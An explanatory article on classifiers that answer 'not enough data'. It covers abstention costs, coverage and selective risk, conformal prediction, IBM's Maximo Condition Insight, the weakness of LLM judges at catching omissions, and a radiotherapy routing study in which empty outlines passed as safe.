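# "Not Enough Data" as a Classifier Output: Abstention Under Sparse Evidence and the Failures It Can Hide

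## What a "not enough data" answer means

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a few categories. In industrial maintenance, the cases are machines and the categories state whether a machine needs work. For example, a cooling-water pump might have a vibration sensor that has stopped transmitting and only two work orders (records of maintenance jobs) on file, one for a routine seal replacement and one that reads "noisy, checked". A classifier could label the pump "normal" because nothing on file shows a fault, "needs attention" because a noisy pump that nobody can monitor may be close to failing, or "not enough data". *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM maintenance system that uses these three categories. Some medical classifiers have an equivalent of "not enough data" called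 "indeterminate".

"Not enough data" is an *abstention*, an answer the classifier gives in place of a verdict such as "normal" or "needs attention". Many classifiers compute a score for each case, such as an estimated probability of failure or a count of usable records, and the *threshold* is the score that separates verdicts from abstentions. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that receive a verdict, and the *abstention rate* is the share that do not. If a classifier abstains on 300 of 1,000 pumps, its abstention rate is 30% and its coverage is 70%.

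Some of those 1,000 pumps are failing, whatever the classifier outputs, and their share is the *base rate*. A failing pump that the classifier labels normal is a *false negative*. When it breaks down, anyone can find the wrong verdict in the log. If the classifier abstains on a failing pump and nobody then examines it, the case is a *silent false negative*, a real failure that the system neither flags nor sends to anyone, so the log records no error. How often this happens can differ by *site* (the plant, building or hospital a case comes from) and by *asset type* (the kind of equipment, or in medicine the patient group). An old plant with few sensors may well have both a higher base rate and a higher abstention rate than a new one.

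### Two reasons to abstain

A classifier may be unsure about a pump because it has ample but conflicting evidence. Suppose the pump has ten years of readings, its vibration is high, its temperature and flow are fine, and half of the 300 earlier pumps with this pattern turned out to be failing. Another month of the same readings will change little, so an engineer has to decide. A classifier may also be unsure because it has very little evidence, for example when the pump has only two work orders or is a model that never appeared in the training data. In that case, a working sensor might resolve the uncertainty in a day.

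The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses *ambiguity rejection* for abstention in regions where the model cannot recover the right answer, and *novelty rejection* for abstention on cases too unlike the training data. A related distinction is between aleatoric uncertainty, the irreducible randomness of an outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, the lack of knowledge that more data could remove. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) traces that distinction to risk analysis and reliability engineering, the latter closely related to machine maintenance.

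The dead sensor doesn't fit neatly into these pairs. If it transmits garbage, the readings resemble nothing in the training data, and Hendrickx and colleagues list broken sensors as a source of novelty. If it transmits nothing, the classifier has only two work orders to go on, and these match many pumps, including some that are failing. More training examples with the same gap would not help distinguish those pumps, so the case is ambiguous by the survey's definitions. The operator still lacks evidence, though, and one vibration reading could be enough to settle the case. It is more useful to ask what would resolve the case (a measurement on this machine, more examples of its kind, an engineer's judgement) than which technical term applies.

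A small calculation shows how far thin evidence and ample evidence can differ while looking the same. Suppose the classifier has 3 records of comparable pumps, and none of the 3 was failing. For another pump it has 300 such records, again with no failures. The observed failure rate is zero both times. To find how high the true rate could be, start from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely before anyone looks at the records. If the true rate is $\theta$, the chance of $n$ records without a failure is $(1-\theta)^n$. After $n$ such records, the probability that the true rate exceeds some value $u$ works out at $(1-u)^{n+1}$. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

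$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}$$

For 3 records the bound is about 53%, and for 300 it is about 1%. The average estimate, $1/(n+2)$, is 20% for 3 records and 0.3% for 300. The pump whose pattern led to failure 150 times in 300 almost certainly has a failure rate near 50%, with 90% of the probability between 45% and 55%. The pump with 3 clean records has about the same worst plausible rate, but its rate could just as well be 2%.

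The uniform prior is pessimistic for most equipment, and the choice of prior strongly affects the bound when records are few. If the operator instead expects 5% of pumps to be failing (a Beta(1, 19) prior), the bound for 3 clean records drops from 53% to about 13%, while the bound for 300 stays near 1%. A "normal" verdict based on 3 records therefore rests mostly on the operator's beliefs about pumps in general rather than on evidence about this one.

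Some systems report the two reasons separately. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test in which AI systems audit 750 hospital patient cases, provides two abstention categories: "Lack of Data" for cases that more evidence could resolve, and "Medically Ambiguous" for cases that need expert interpretation even after a full review. All 16 systems tested abstained too little, each giving definite verdicts on undecidable cases at a higher rate than it abstained on decidable ones. Offering an abstention category therefore does not guarantee that a system will use it when it should. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) makes a similar distinction between actions, letting a medical language model either ask for the missing information or hand the case to a clinician. On synthetic cases, separating these actions revealed differences between models that a single "abstain" option had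 hidden.

Conformal prediction offers a statistical way to make the same separation. It compares a new case with past examples and returns every label that remains plausible at a chosen error level. With two possible labels, the result can contain both or neither. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, interpret "both" as ambiguity and "neither" as novelty. Scores designed to measure the two kinds of uncertainty directly are less dependable. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* cites earlier work in which learned estimates of the two kinds put cases in much the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78. An operator who sees "not enough data" from a system built on such a score therefore cannot assume that more data would help.

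### Chow's rule and the price of abstaining

The classical account of when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let $p$ be the probability, given the evidence, that the pump is failing. The verdict "normal" is wrong with probability $p$ and "needs attention" with probability $1-p$, so the better of the two is wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost a fixed amount $c$. The classifier should then abstain when

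$$\min(p,\,1-p) > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c < p < 1-c.$$

The total loss is a sum over cases, so choosing the option with the lowest expected loss in each case minimizes the expected total. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of $c = 0.2$, where $c$ is the loss for abstaining and a wrong verdict has a loss of 1. The classifier then flags a case if its probability of being positive is above 80%, clears it if the probability is below 20%, and abstains in between. If $c$ is one half or more, the classifier never abstains, because guessing at random between the two verdicts has an expected loss of only one half.

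A missed failure and a needless repair rarely cost the same. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state that, whatever the costs, a classifier should abstain when the expected cost of its best verdict exceeds the cost of abstaining. Suppose a missed failure costs 50,000 dollars, a needless repair visit 1,000, and an engineer's look at an abstained case 500. If $p$ is the probability of failure, calling the pump normal costs $50{,}000\,p$ on average, and flagging it costs $1{,}000\,(1-p)$. Both exceed 500 when $p$ is between 1% and 50%, so the classifier should abstain in that range. Under the uniform prior, it abstains on the pump with 3 clean records (20%) and calls the pump with 300 (0.3%) normal.

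That result depends on an estimate of $p$ that reflects how few records there are. Chow's rule takes $p$ as known. If an engineer inserts the observed failure rate, 3 clean records give $p = 0$ and the classifier clears the pump with complete confidence. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) makes this objection in general terms: the classical rule assumes full knowledge of how evidence and outcomes relate, so it allows only for randomness in the outcomes. The paper's alternative compares the trained classifier with an ideal one that has this knowledge, and abstains when the expected gap in performance exceeds a set threshold. This is closer to the literal meaning of "not enough data", because with enough training data the gap closes even where outcomes remain noisy.

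The other assumption is that abstaining carries the same penalty, $c$, whether or not the pump is failing. That can be true only if someone then handles the case and $c$ covers the effort. In some older applications, someone did. *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992) describes a US government system for reading hand-printed forms, in which a person would type in the characters that the machine rejected. The penalty for a rejection was the typing time, and a rejected character was hard to overlook because the form was incomplete without it. In a plant, an abstention leaves no visible gap, because the pump keeps running and the maintenance schedule looks complete.

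For the pump at 20%, abstaining costs 500 dollars if an engineer handles the case, while flagging costs 800 on average. If nobody handles it, abstaining has an expected cost of 10,000 dollars, the same as calling the pump normal. Abstaining is then never cheaper than clearing, so the choice is between clearing and flagging. At these prices, flagging has the lower expected cost once $p$ passes about 2%. Without an engineer, the classifier should therefore output "needs attention" across nearly the whole band where Chow's rule would abstain.

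Between full handling and none there is imperfect handling. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a term for it. Let $q$ be the probability that the machine's answer is right, $L$ the loss from an error, $c$ the cost of a review and $r_H$ the chance that the answer is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the answer costs $(1-q)L$ on average and reviewing it costs $c + r_H L$, so review pays only if

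$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}.$$

Deferring to a reviewer who is wrong as often as the classifier does not reduce errors. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) counts the reviewer's mistakes among the drawbacks of deferring, and *Decide, Ask, or Defer* points out that inappropriate deferral can delay care or add to clinicians' workload. Each site therefore needs to measure these drawbacks, which may grow with the number of cases already waiting.

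An evaluation can easily conceal this assumption. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AI systems on the hospital audit cases and sent the less confident answers to a human reviewer, whom they assumed to be right 90% of the time. Together, the system and reviewer had to get 76% of cases correct. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro met this target only by sending all 375 test cases to the reviewer, so its score of exactly 90% was just the reviewer's assumed accuracy. The study marks this result as "not a deployment", but a summary table without that note would have ranked the system first.

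### Coverage against error

Setting $c$ is hard when an error and an abstention have costs in different units, and many studies skip it and report two rates instead. For $n$ cases, let $g_i = 1$ if case $i$ receives a verdict and 0 if the classifier abstains, and let $e_i = 1$ if the classifier's answer for that case is (or would have been) wrong. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i g_i}{n}, \qquad \text{error among classified cases} = \frac{\sum_i g_i\, e_i}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

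Researchers usually call the second quantity selective risk, as Heng and Soh (2025) do in *Know When to Abstain*. A stricter threshold lowers coverage. If the confidence score is reliable, it also lowers the error, because the classifier abstains first on the cases it is most likely to get wrong. *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026) reports that accuracy on synthetic factory data rose from 95.10% to 98.17% with coverage held at 90% or more.

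The amount of error a classifier avoids by abstaining on a given share of cases depends on the score. In the READY tests, Chatrath and colleagues found that when the models answered every case, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8%. On the half of the cases where each was most confident, Sonnet 5 got 83.7% right and GPT-5.4 got 79.2%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* notes that with a poor score, the error may even rise at some thresholds. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) warns that abstention sometimes reduces errors only for the majority groups in the data. The same could happen in a fleet dominated by one asset type.

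A stricter confidence threshold can lower the error rate while leaving more failures unflagged. Among pumps that the classifier flags with 60% confidence, six in ten are failing and four are false alarms, if that confidence is accurate. A stricter threshold moves the whole group into "not enough data". This removes a group with a 40% error rate from the classified cases, so their average error falls, but the plant loses six correct flags for every ten pumps moved. Tightening the threshold can only remove flags, so it never increases the number of failures flagged. The error rate excludes these lost flags because abstained cases appear in neither its numerator nor its denominator. Franc and colleagues observe that, for this reason, a classifier's predictions in the region where it abstains can be arbitrary without affecting selective risk.

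Dividing by all cases instead does not fix this. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) compares error rates calculated only over cases with a verdict to rates calculated over all cases, and points out that rates over all cases in effect treat each deferral as a correct output. That may be fair when a doctor follows up every deferral with a more accurate test. If nobody follows up, a false negative rate calculated over all cases falls each time a failing pump moves from "normal" to "not enough data", even though the pump is no closer to being repaired.

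## One deployed system: 1,500 industrial assets in three categories

Condition Insight, part of IBM's Maximo software for managing equipment and maintenance, sorts machines into "normal", "needs attention" and "not enough data". IBM added support for it to a software component on 24 December 2025 (IBM, 2025) and published the main 9.2 release of that component on 25 June 2026 (IBM, 2026). Stein (2026), in *Maximo Technical Touchpoint*, lists it among the key new capabilities of Maximo 9.2, so plants can now buy it. O'Donncha and colleagues (March 2026) explain how the system works and report a test on about 1,500 assets.

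### From maintenance records to a category

When a maintenance worker selects a machine, ordinary program code first assembles an evidence packet from the plant's records. The packet contains the machine's age, manufacturer, site and priority, along with a count of its work orders and a breakdown into preventive jobs and repairs. It also includes alerts, health scores, summaries of meter readings, and entries from a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering table of the ways a type of machine can fail and what to do about each. This step uses no language model, so the same records always produce the same packet.

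Thin evidence can already look like good news at this stage. For a gauge such as temperature or pressure, the code takes the mean $\bar v$ and standard deviation $s$ of the $N$ recorded readings, and marks a reading $v_i$ as an anomaly when

$$|z_i| = \frac{|v_i-\bar v|}{s} > z_{\text{thresh}}.$$

The suspect reading is included in the mean and the standard deviation, so $|z_i|$ can never exceed $(N-1)/\sqrt{N}$, which is about 2.85 for ten readings. O'Donncha and colleagues do not publish their threshold, but at the common choice of 3, this test could never flag an anomaly on a gauge with ten readings, however hot the pump ran. A separate check for abrupt jumps between readings might still catch the problem. Meters that record running totals, such as hours of operation, have a similar weakness. The code records long flat periods, but these appear both when a pump is switched off and when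 its meter has failed.

A language model then receives the packet with a prompt containing the rules for choosing a category and an instruction to use only the packet. The model returns a category with an explanation, up to seven insights, up to seven recommendations and a confidence level. In parallel, the system applies fixed rules to the same packet to derive a category, and checks the model's choice against it.

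The packet for the cooling-water pump with the dead sensor would list two work orders, one of them the "noisy, checked" order; a vibration meter with no recent readings; and a table entry linking noise to bearing wear. That link holds for pumps in general, but nothing in the packet shows whether this pump's bearing is worn. An unconstrained language model could easily diagnose bearing wear, and a technician might then open up a healthy pump. O'Donncha and colleagues designed the rules to suppress such conclusions, and the model can answer "not enough data" instead.

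### The test and its two inferences

The 1,500 assets came from 16 asset classes and 14 sites. O'Donncha and colleagues report that a "substantial portion" of them were classified as "not enough data", which they interpret as conservative behaviour. They also found that the shares of the three categories were stable across sites, and infer that the thresholds were not overfitted to particular plants.

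The paper does not give the size of the "not enough data" category, so "substantial" could mean 200 machines or 700. It also omits the threshold values, the results for each site, and any record of which assets later failed. Without that record, nobody can work out how many failing machines the system flagged, cleared or left without a verdict, or whether it had any silent false negatives.

A cautious system would put many assets in the "not enough data" category. But the category could also be large because a rule requires records an old plant never kept, or because a site never connected its meters to Maximo. To distinguish these explanations, a test needs cases whose correct treatment is known in advance. The hospital audit test by Chatrath and colleagues had such cases, but the IBM test did not.

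Whether abstaining is conservative also depends on which mistake plant operators most want to avoid. Abstaining on the noisy pump avoids an unsupported diagnosis and the cost of a needless repair, but it doesn't protect against a breakdown if nobody follows up.

The inference about overfitting is weaker, because plants in quite different condition can have equal category shares. A proper test needs held-out sites, whose data were not used to set the thresholds.

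### What the six metrics measure

O'Donncha and colleagues also evaluated the system's text, using two language models as judges, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each judge received the evidence packet, the system's output and the instructions the system was supposed to follow, and graded every insight and recommendation from 1 to 3 on qualities such as factual support. The researchers varied the amount of evidence and the model that wrote the output. They also compared the deployed prompt with a "naive" one that specified the same output format but left out the rules. The evaluation produced six metrics.

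| Metric | What it counts | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Share of statements with the lowest grade for factual support | Important facts that the output leaves out; errors in the records themselves |
| Specificity | Share of statements that name definite components, failure modes or records | A precise diagnosis that is wrong |
| Contradiction | Share of outputs whose statements conflict | An output that is consistent and wrong |
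| Redundancy | Share of statements that repeat another statement | A warning that is missing altogether |
| Insight count | Average number of insights per asset | Whether the insights are correct or useful |
| Agreement with the rules | Share of assets where the model and the fixed rules choose the same category | Assets where both choose the wrong category |

The rate of unsupported claims comes closest to measuring invented diagnoses, the problem that abstention is meant to prevent. The paper's text and table disagree on this rate, with one giving 0.008 and the other 0.002. Either would be very low, but the fourfold gap matters more to someone checking whether a later version has got worse. The metric is also lenient, because a statement that goes partly beyond the evidence gets a 2, and only a 1 counts as unsupported. "Noise reported, which indicates bearing wear" might well get a 2 if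 the noise is on file, even though the wear is a guess.

Specific output is useful to a technician, who can do more with "replace the drive-end bearing" than with "monitor the pump". But grading for specificity can penalize a system for admitting that records are thin. Judges must give the lowest grade to generic statements that cite no component, work order or meter, so "very little is known about this pump" would count against the system even when it is the most important thing to tell the technician. Low contradiction and redundancy make the output easier to read, but they have little to do with whether the pump is failing.

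#### Insight count

The insight count fell from 4.9 per asset with the naive prompt to 3.2 with the deployed one. O'Donncha and colleagues list this metric under "coverage and caution", where coverage means how much the system writes about an asset, not the share of assets that receive a verdict. They propose it as a way to see how the quantity of output adapts to the available evidence. By that standard the result is disappointing, because the count barely changed with the amount of evidence.

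A shorter list is also ambiguous, because the average is the same whether the model dropped 1.7 invented insights per asset or 1.7 valid warnings. An engineer could review the insights that disappeared between the two prompts and judge which were worth having.

#### Agreement with the rules

The model chose the same category as the fixed rules in 91% of cases according to one part of the paper and 89% according to another, which would mean 135 or 165 disagreements across 1,500 assets. Because the prompt contains the rules for choosing a category, the metric mostly measures how well the model follows written instructions, and O'Donncha and colleagues present it that way, under the heading of rule compliance. The figure is still useful to an operator who worries that a language model will make up its own criteria.

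A model can agree with the rules and still be wrong about the state of the machine. Suppose the rules assign "not enough data" to every pump with fewer than three work orders, and 40 such pumps are failing. A model that follows the rules perfectly scores 100% agreement and flags none of the 40. If it instead answers "needs attention" for one of them, a noisy pump, its agreement score falls, even though this is the only failing pump it has caught. The 135 to 165 disagreements would be a good place to start inspecting machines, since the rule may be wrong in some of them.

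The naive prompt is little help as a comparison here because it does not contain the rules. A model given this prompt can match them only by arriving at similar criteria on its own. A gap between the two prompts would show that telling a model the rules makes it more likely to follow them.

### Why a language-model judge may overlook omissions

The judges in the IBM study graded "completeness" by the number of insights. Seven insights earned the top grade, three to six the middle one, and fewer than three the lowest. An output could list seven trivial insights, leave out the work order about the noise, and still get the top grade.

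Asking the judges directly whether anything important was missing might not have helped much. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on 500 pairs of clinical notes. The notes in each pair were identical except that one contained a single error. Either a fact established by the consultation transcript had been removed, or a fact had been added or altered. A judge read the transcript and scored each note. The main measure was how often the flawed note scored lower than the intact one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.50. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

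Changing the instructions mostly changed how often the judges flagged notes. When Fox and colleagues told the simplest judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy, it flagged 40.3% of notes with an omission, up from 9.6%, and 31.8% of intact notes, up from 8.9%. Their explanation is that an added error gives the judge text to compare with the transcript, while an omission doesn't.

Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking whether each one appeared in the note did help. One version, which listed and checked in separate steps, caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 2.7% of intact ones. Another, which did both in a single prompt, caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both still missed most omissions, and both performed poorly when the missing fact was mentioned again elsewhere in the note.

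*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for chatbot answers to patients' questions. The chance that a judge ranked a random incomplete answer as worse than a random complete one (the AUC) was 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases.

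These figures come from medical texts and should not be expected to hold exactly for pumps. They also depend on the judge model. In one of the designs Fox and colleagues tested, the main judge caught almost no omissions, while a model from Google's Gemini family caught about 20%, with false alarms below 4%. Maintenance packets are more structured than conversations, which should make a fact-by-fact check easier. But the IBM judges had the same basic task of comparing a source with a text about it, and nobody asked them to list the facts first. The low rate of unsupported claims they found is therefore better evidence that the system invents little than that it leaves little out.

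A dead sensor is even harder for the judge to catch. The judge can find the "noisy, checked" work order in the packet even when the output doesn't reflect it, but if the vibration readings never reached the packet, the judge has no source for them, and its instructions forbid it to look elsewhere. A plant could apply the same remedy one step earlier by listing the measurements each type of asset should have and using ordinary code to check which are missing.

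### The case for the design, and where it is heading

O'Donncha and colleagues offer the categories as advice, not as a substitute for inspection. The system triggers no intervention, and a maintenance worker reviews the evidence before deciding what to do. The researchers report that practitioners preferred explanations of why a machine needs work and what to do next over raw alerts. They also argue that reliability in such systems depends more on structured evidence and explicit rules than on the choice of language model.

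This is a good defence against wrong flags. A technician who reads "needs attention" can check the cited work orders and learn within minutes that the fault was repaired last spring. It also works for an abstention if someone reads it, since the technician may remember the noise or walk over and listen. Abstaining is better than giving a confident diagnosis without evidence.

The defence is weaker for machines that nobody reviews. Workers use the output to decide which assets to look at next, and an abstention gives them no hypothesis to follow up and no reason to put that asset ahead of a flagged one. Review also requires people who know the equipment. IBM's announcement of the 9.2 release, in Reliabilityweb's *Introducing Maximo Application Suite 9.2*, lists reduced dependence on individual expertise among the benefits of Condition Insight. That may well be true for machines with good records,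 but where records are poor, a technician's memory may be the best evidence the plant has.

Condition Insight may not remain advisory. In its product announcement, IBM promises that the system will "soon" create or update work orders automatically, with minimal user intervention. IBM also advertises results in seconds without data integration or technical set-up, but does not mention in the announcement that the result may be "not enough data". If a "needs attention" verdict creates a work order and an abstention does not, flagged pumps will be repaired sooner, but a pump with a dead sensor will wait until someone notices it. IBM or the plant could prevent this by making an abstention open a job too, such as replacing the sensor.

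## Identify the rule that decides when evidence is insufficient

A system needs a rule to decide when to answer "not enough data". Most use an evidence gate, a threshold on a confidence score, a test of whether the case resembles past data, or a language model's own judgement. Some combine these, as IBM's Condition Insight does when it checks a language model's category against fixed rules. The choice of rule affects which failing machines are labelled "not enough data" and which are wrongly cleared.

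### Evidence gates

An evidence gate is a fixed rule that blocks a verdict unless certain measurements or records are present. For the pump, it might require a vibration reading from the past week and three work orders. Ordinary code can apply the rule, and the same records always give the same answer. The output can also name the missing item, so a technician knows to replace the sensor.

The hard part is deciding what evidence to require, which can depend on the verdict. Chatrath and colleagues worked with clinicians to write such requirements for their hospital audit cases. One question is whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, which doctors judge from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. One sufficiently raised value is enough for a "yes", but a "no" needs at least two values in the 48 hours, because a single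 normal value could miss the peak. Similarly, one very high vibration reading can justify inspecting a pump, but a normal reading on Monday cannot rule out a fault on Thursday.

Another question in the same test is whether a patient had a CT or MRI scan during a stay in intensive care. If the file contains no scan orders, the answer is "no" only when the record of orders is complete. Maintenance records need the same check. A pump with no repair orders may be reliable, or technicians at its site may make repairs without filing orders.

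Developers can calculate the required number of records from the failure rate they can tolerate, though they often choose it by feel. Under the uniform prior used earlier, an operator needs 58 failure-free records of comparable pumps before the 95% upper bound on the failure rate drops below 5%. An operator who already expects about 5% of pumps to be failing needs 40 such records.

A gate checks only that evidence exists, so a sensor stuck at a normal value will pass. A gate can also block warnings. The noisy pump's vibration sensor is dead, so a gate that requires vibration data for every verdict turns a possible "needs attention" into "not enough data", even though the noise is just as worrying without that data. It is usually better to apply the gate only to "normal", so that missing evidence stops the system from clearing a machine but not from flagging it.

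### Thresholds on a confidence score

A classifier can abstain when its confidence score is too low, as in Chow's rule. The score is often the probability of the most likely label. This method can be used with almost any classifier and works well when evidence conflicts. But it detects missing evidence only if missing evidence lowers the score, which is often not guaranteed.

#### The Mayo Clinic study

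*Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours* (Moon, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly this can go wrong. Before radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, software outlines the healthy organs so that planners can limit their radiation exposure. A second program, the router, estimates the risk that an outline is wrong and either passes it or sends it to a human reviewer. A pass is equivalent to "normal". "Coverage" in the study means the share of outlines passed, which is a narrower measure than the share that receive a verdict.

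The researchers examined 3,968 archived outlines from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. In 1,167 of them, the software's outline was empty, although a clinician had drawn the organ. Two routers each passed all 1,167, which made up about 76% of everything they passed.

The problem began with how errors were defined. A program compared the radiation dose inside the software's outline with the dose inside the clinician's, and recorded an error if, for example, they differed by more than 20%. An empty outline has no dose to compare, so the program labeled it "no error". A router trained on such labels can learn that empty outlines are safe.

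Both routers scored well on the usual measure. Of the 964 outlines labelled as errors, one passed 3 and the other 9, so each caught about 99%. That figure left out the empty outlines, which nobody had counted as errors, so those that passed became silent false negatives. When the researchers applied a rule that sent every empty outline to review, the share passed fell from about 38% to 9% for both routers. Most of the reviewing time the routers appeared to save therefore came from not looking at organs the software had failed to outline. Empty outlines still made up more than 36% of passes after the researchers excluded four structures that often lacked measurements, so the pattern was not confined to a few difficult organs.

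#### Why no threshold could fix it

Moon and colleagues then ran a controlled test on a public radiotherapy data set. They took clinicians' outlines and shifted, shrank, enlarged, cut or emptied them, then trained a new router. On 5,981 outlines from 100 test patients, it was fairly good at ranking errors as riskier, with an AUROC (another name for the AUC) of 0.833. But it passed all 544 outlines that it could not evaluate. The researchers had emptied 542 of these on purpose, and the other two had vanished when shrunk.

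A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the router gave the empty outlines the lowest risk scores. Tightening the threshold removes the riskiest passes first, so the router would send every measurable outline to review before any empty one. On the validation data, any threshold strict enough to remove all 218 unevaluable outlines left no passes. A tightened threshold that passed 493 outlines still passed all 218 unevaluable ones. A gate that required a non-empty outline and a full set of measurements also passed 493 outlines, all of them evaluable.

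The AUROC did little to reveal the problem, because it is higher when a router ranks empty outlines labeled "no error" as low risk. Even if every empty outline scored below every error, excluding the empty outlines would lower the AUROC only to about 0.81.

#### Three repairs compared

The researchers compared the original design with three repairs on 14,223 outlines, of which 1,297 were unevaluable. One repair added the gate. Another trained the router only on evaluable outlines, which kept empty outlines labelled as safe out of its training data. The third trained a three-state model that could predict "error", "no error" or "unavailable", and counted a likely "unavailable" as a risk.

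| Design | Share of all outlines passed | Share of evaluable outlines passed | Unevaluable outlines passed | Share of labelled errors sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original router | 23.43% | 15.75% | 1,297 | 99.05% |
| Original router plus gate | 14.31% | 15.75% | 0 | 99.05% |
| Trained only on evaluable outlines | 14.74% | 16.22% | 0 | 99.01% |
| Three-state model | 14.72% | 16.19% | 0 | 99.01% |

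All three repairs worked here, but the gate is the safest choice for an operator because it is built to block any pass that lacks measurements, while the other two have to learn to do this. The router trained only on evaluable outlines behaved differently depending on which numbers the program substituted for missing measurements. Both learned repairs also caught fewer errors on organs left out of their training, so they may miss more faults when a plant buys a new type of pump.

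In a test more like the dead sensor case, Moon and colleagues hid all five dose measurements for 218 intact outlines by clinicians. The original router still passed 133 (61%), while the gate sent all 218 to review. The outlines were fine, so these reviews were unnecessary, but the router had no dose measurements to show that the outlines were fine.

The study does not establish how often empty outlines occur in a clinic. Its archive comes from one centre and includes each organ four times, outlined by versions of the software from different stages of training. The researchers did not re-inspect the original images, so they don't know why the outlines were empty. No clinician judged the error labels, and nearly all the unevaluable outlines in the controlled test were artificial. The mechanism is better established than the rate because it follows from a rule that treats a missing comparison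 as a clean result. A maintenance system follows the same rule if it treats the absence of a vibration alarm as a sign that a machine is working properly.

### Resemblance to past data

A classifier may have every required reading for a pump and produce a confident score even though its training data included no pumps of that model. Conformal prediction tries each possible label on a new case and measures how unusual the case would be with that label, compared with past cases.

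1. Set aside $k$ past pumps whose true condition is known and which the classifier did not train on. These are the calibration pumps.
2. Choose a strangeness score $\alpha$, such as the distance between a pump's readings and those of the most similar training pump in the same condition. Calculate it for each calibration pump.
3. Label the new pump "normal" for the moment and calculate its score. Then do the same with "failing".
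4. For each label $y$, work out the share of pumps at least as strange as the new one, counting the new pump itself:

$$p(y) = \frac{\#\{j : \alpha_j \ge \alpha(y)\} + 1}{k+1}$$

5. Keep every label whose $p(y)$ is above a chosen error level $\varepsilon$. Give a verdict if exactly one label remains, and otherwise abstain.

Suppose there are 99 calibration pumps. If the new pump is labeled "normal", 11 of them are at least as strange as it is, so $p = 12/100 = 0.12$. If it is labeled "failing", only one is, so $p = 0.02$. At an error level of 5%, only "normal" remains and the pump gets a verdict. At 1%, both labels remain and the result is ambiguous. At 15%, neither remains and the pump counts as novel. Because "novel" depends on the error level as well as the pump, an operator should be careful about reading it as a fact about the pump alone.

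The method has a built-in minimum number of records. With $k$ calibration pumps, the smallest possible value of $p$ is $1/(k+1)$, so with 3 pumps it is never below 25%. At an error level of 5%, the system then cannot rule out either label, so it always abstains. It needs at least 19 calibration pumps to rule one out. This is a clear advantage over a classifier that reports a failure rate of zero after 3 clean records.

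The other attraction is a guarantee that holds however poor the underlying classifier is. The set of remaining labels leaves out the true one in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, provided that new and past cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. But the guarantee covers all cases, including those on which the system abstains. For the cases that receive a verdict, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the error rate

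$$\sigma = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{no label})}{P(\text{one label})}.$$

Suppose a plant runs 1,000 pumps through the test at an error level of 5%, and 10 get no label, 400 get one and 590 get both. About 50 of the sets should leave out the true label. The 10 empty sets always do and the 590 two-label sets never do, so the remaining 40 or so errors fall among the 400 single-label sets. That is an error rate of about 10%, twice the level the operator chose. The operator can calculate this without inspecting any pumps, although it is only an estimate when the calibration set is fixed and small.

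The guarantee also doesn't distinguish a missed failure from a false alarm. If 4% of pumps are failing, the test could clear every one of them and still stay within its 5% error limit. Calibrating separately by condition, site or asset type can reduce this problem if each group has enough records, but it may lead to many abstentions. In one example by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, no error level produced verdicts for more than about 40% of cases.

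Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in a plant, where machines age and operators change their loads. The test can also fail when readings are missing. If a program replaces a dead sensor's readings with the fleet average, the pump will look typical. At least one hospital model for detecting sepsis uses a conformal test to decide when to abstain, but a plant that does the same should still put a gate before the test.

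### A language model's own judgement

A language model can read "noisy, checked" and recognize that the note leaves a question open, which a gate that counts work orders cannot do. It can also consider evidence that no developer thought to list. But nobody can inspect its standard for sufficient evidence the way they can inspect a written rule, so an operator has to test it. The test should check both whether the model answers without enough evidence and whether it abstains when it has enough.

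Language models did poorly in early tests of abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including maths problems with necessary facts deleted. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. On one medical set, the models recognized almost none of the cases that called for abstention. When they did abstain, they were usually right to, so the errors were mostly failures to abstain. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, are now well out of date.

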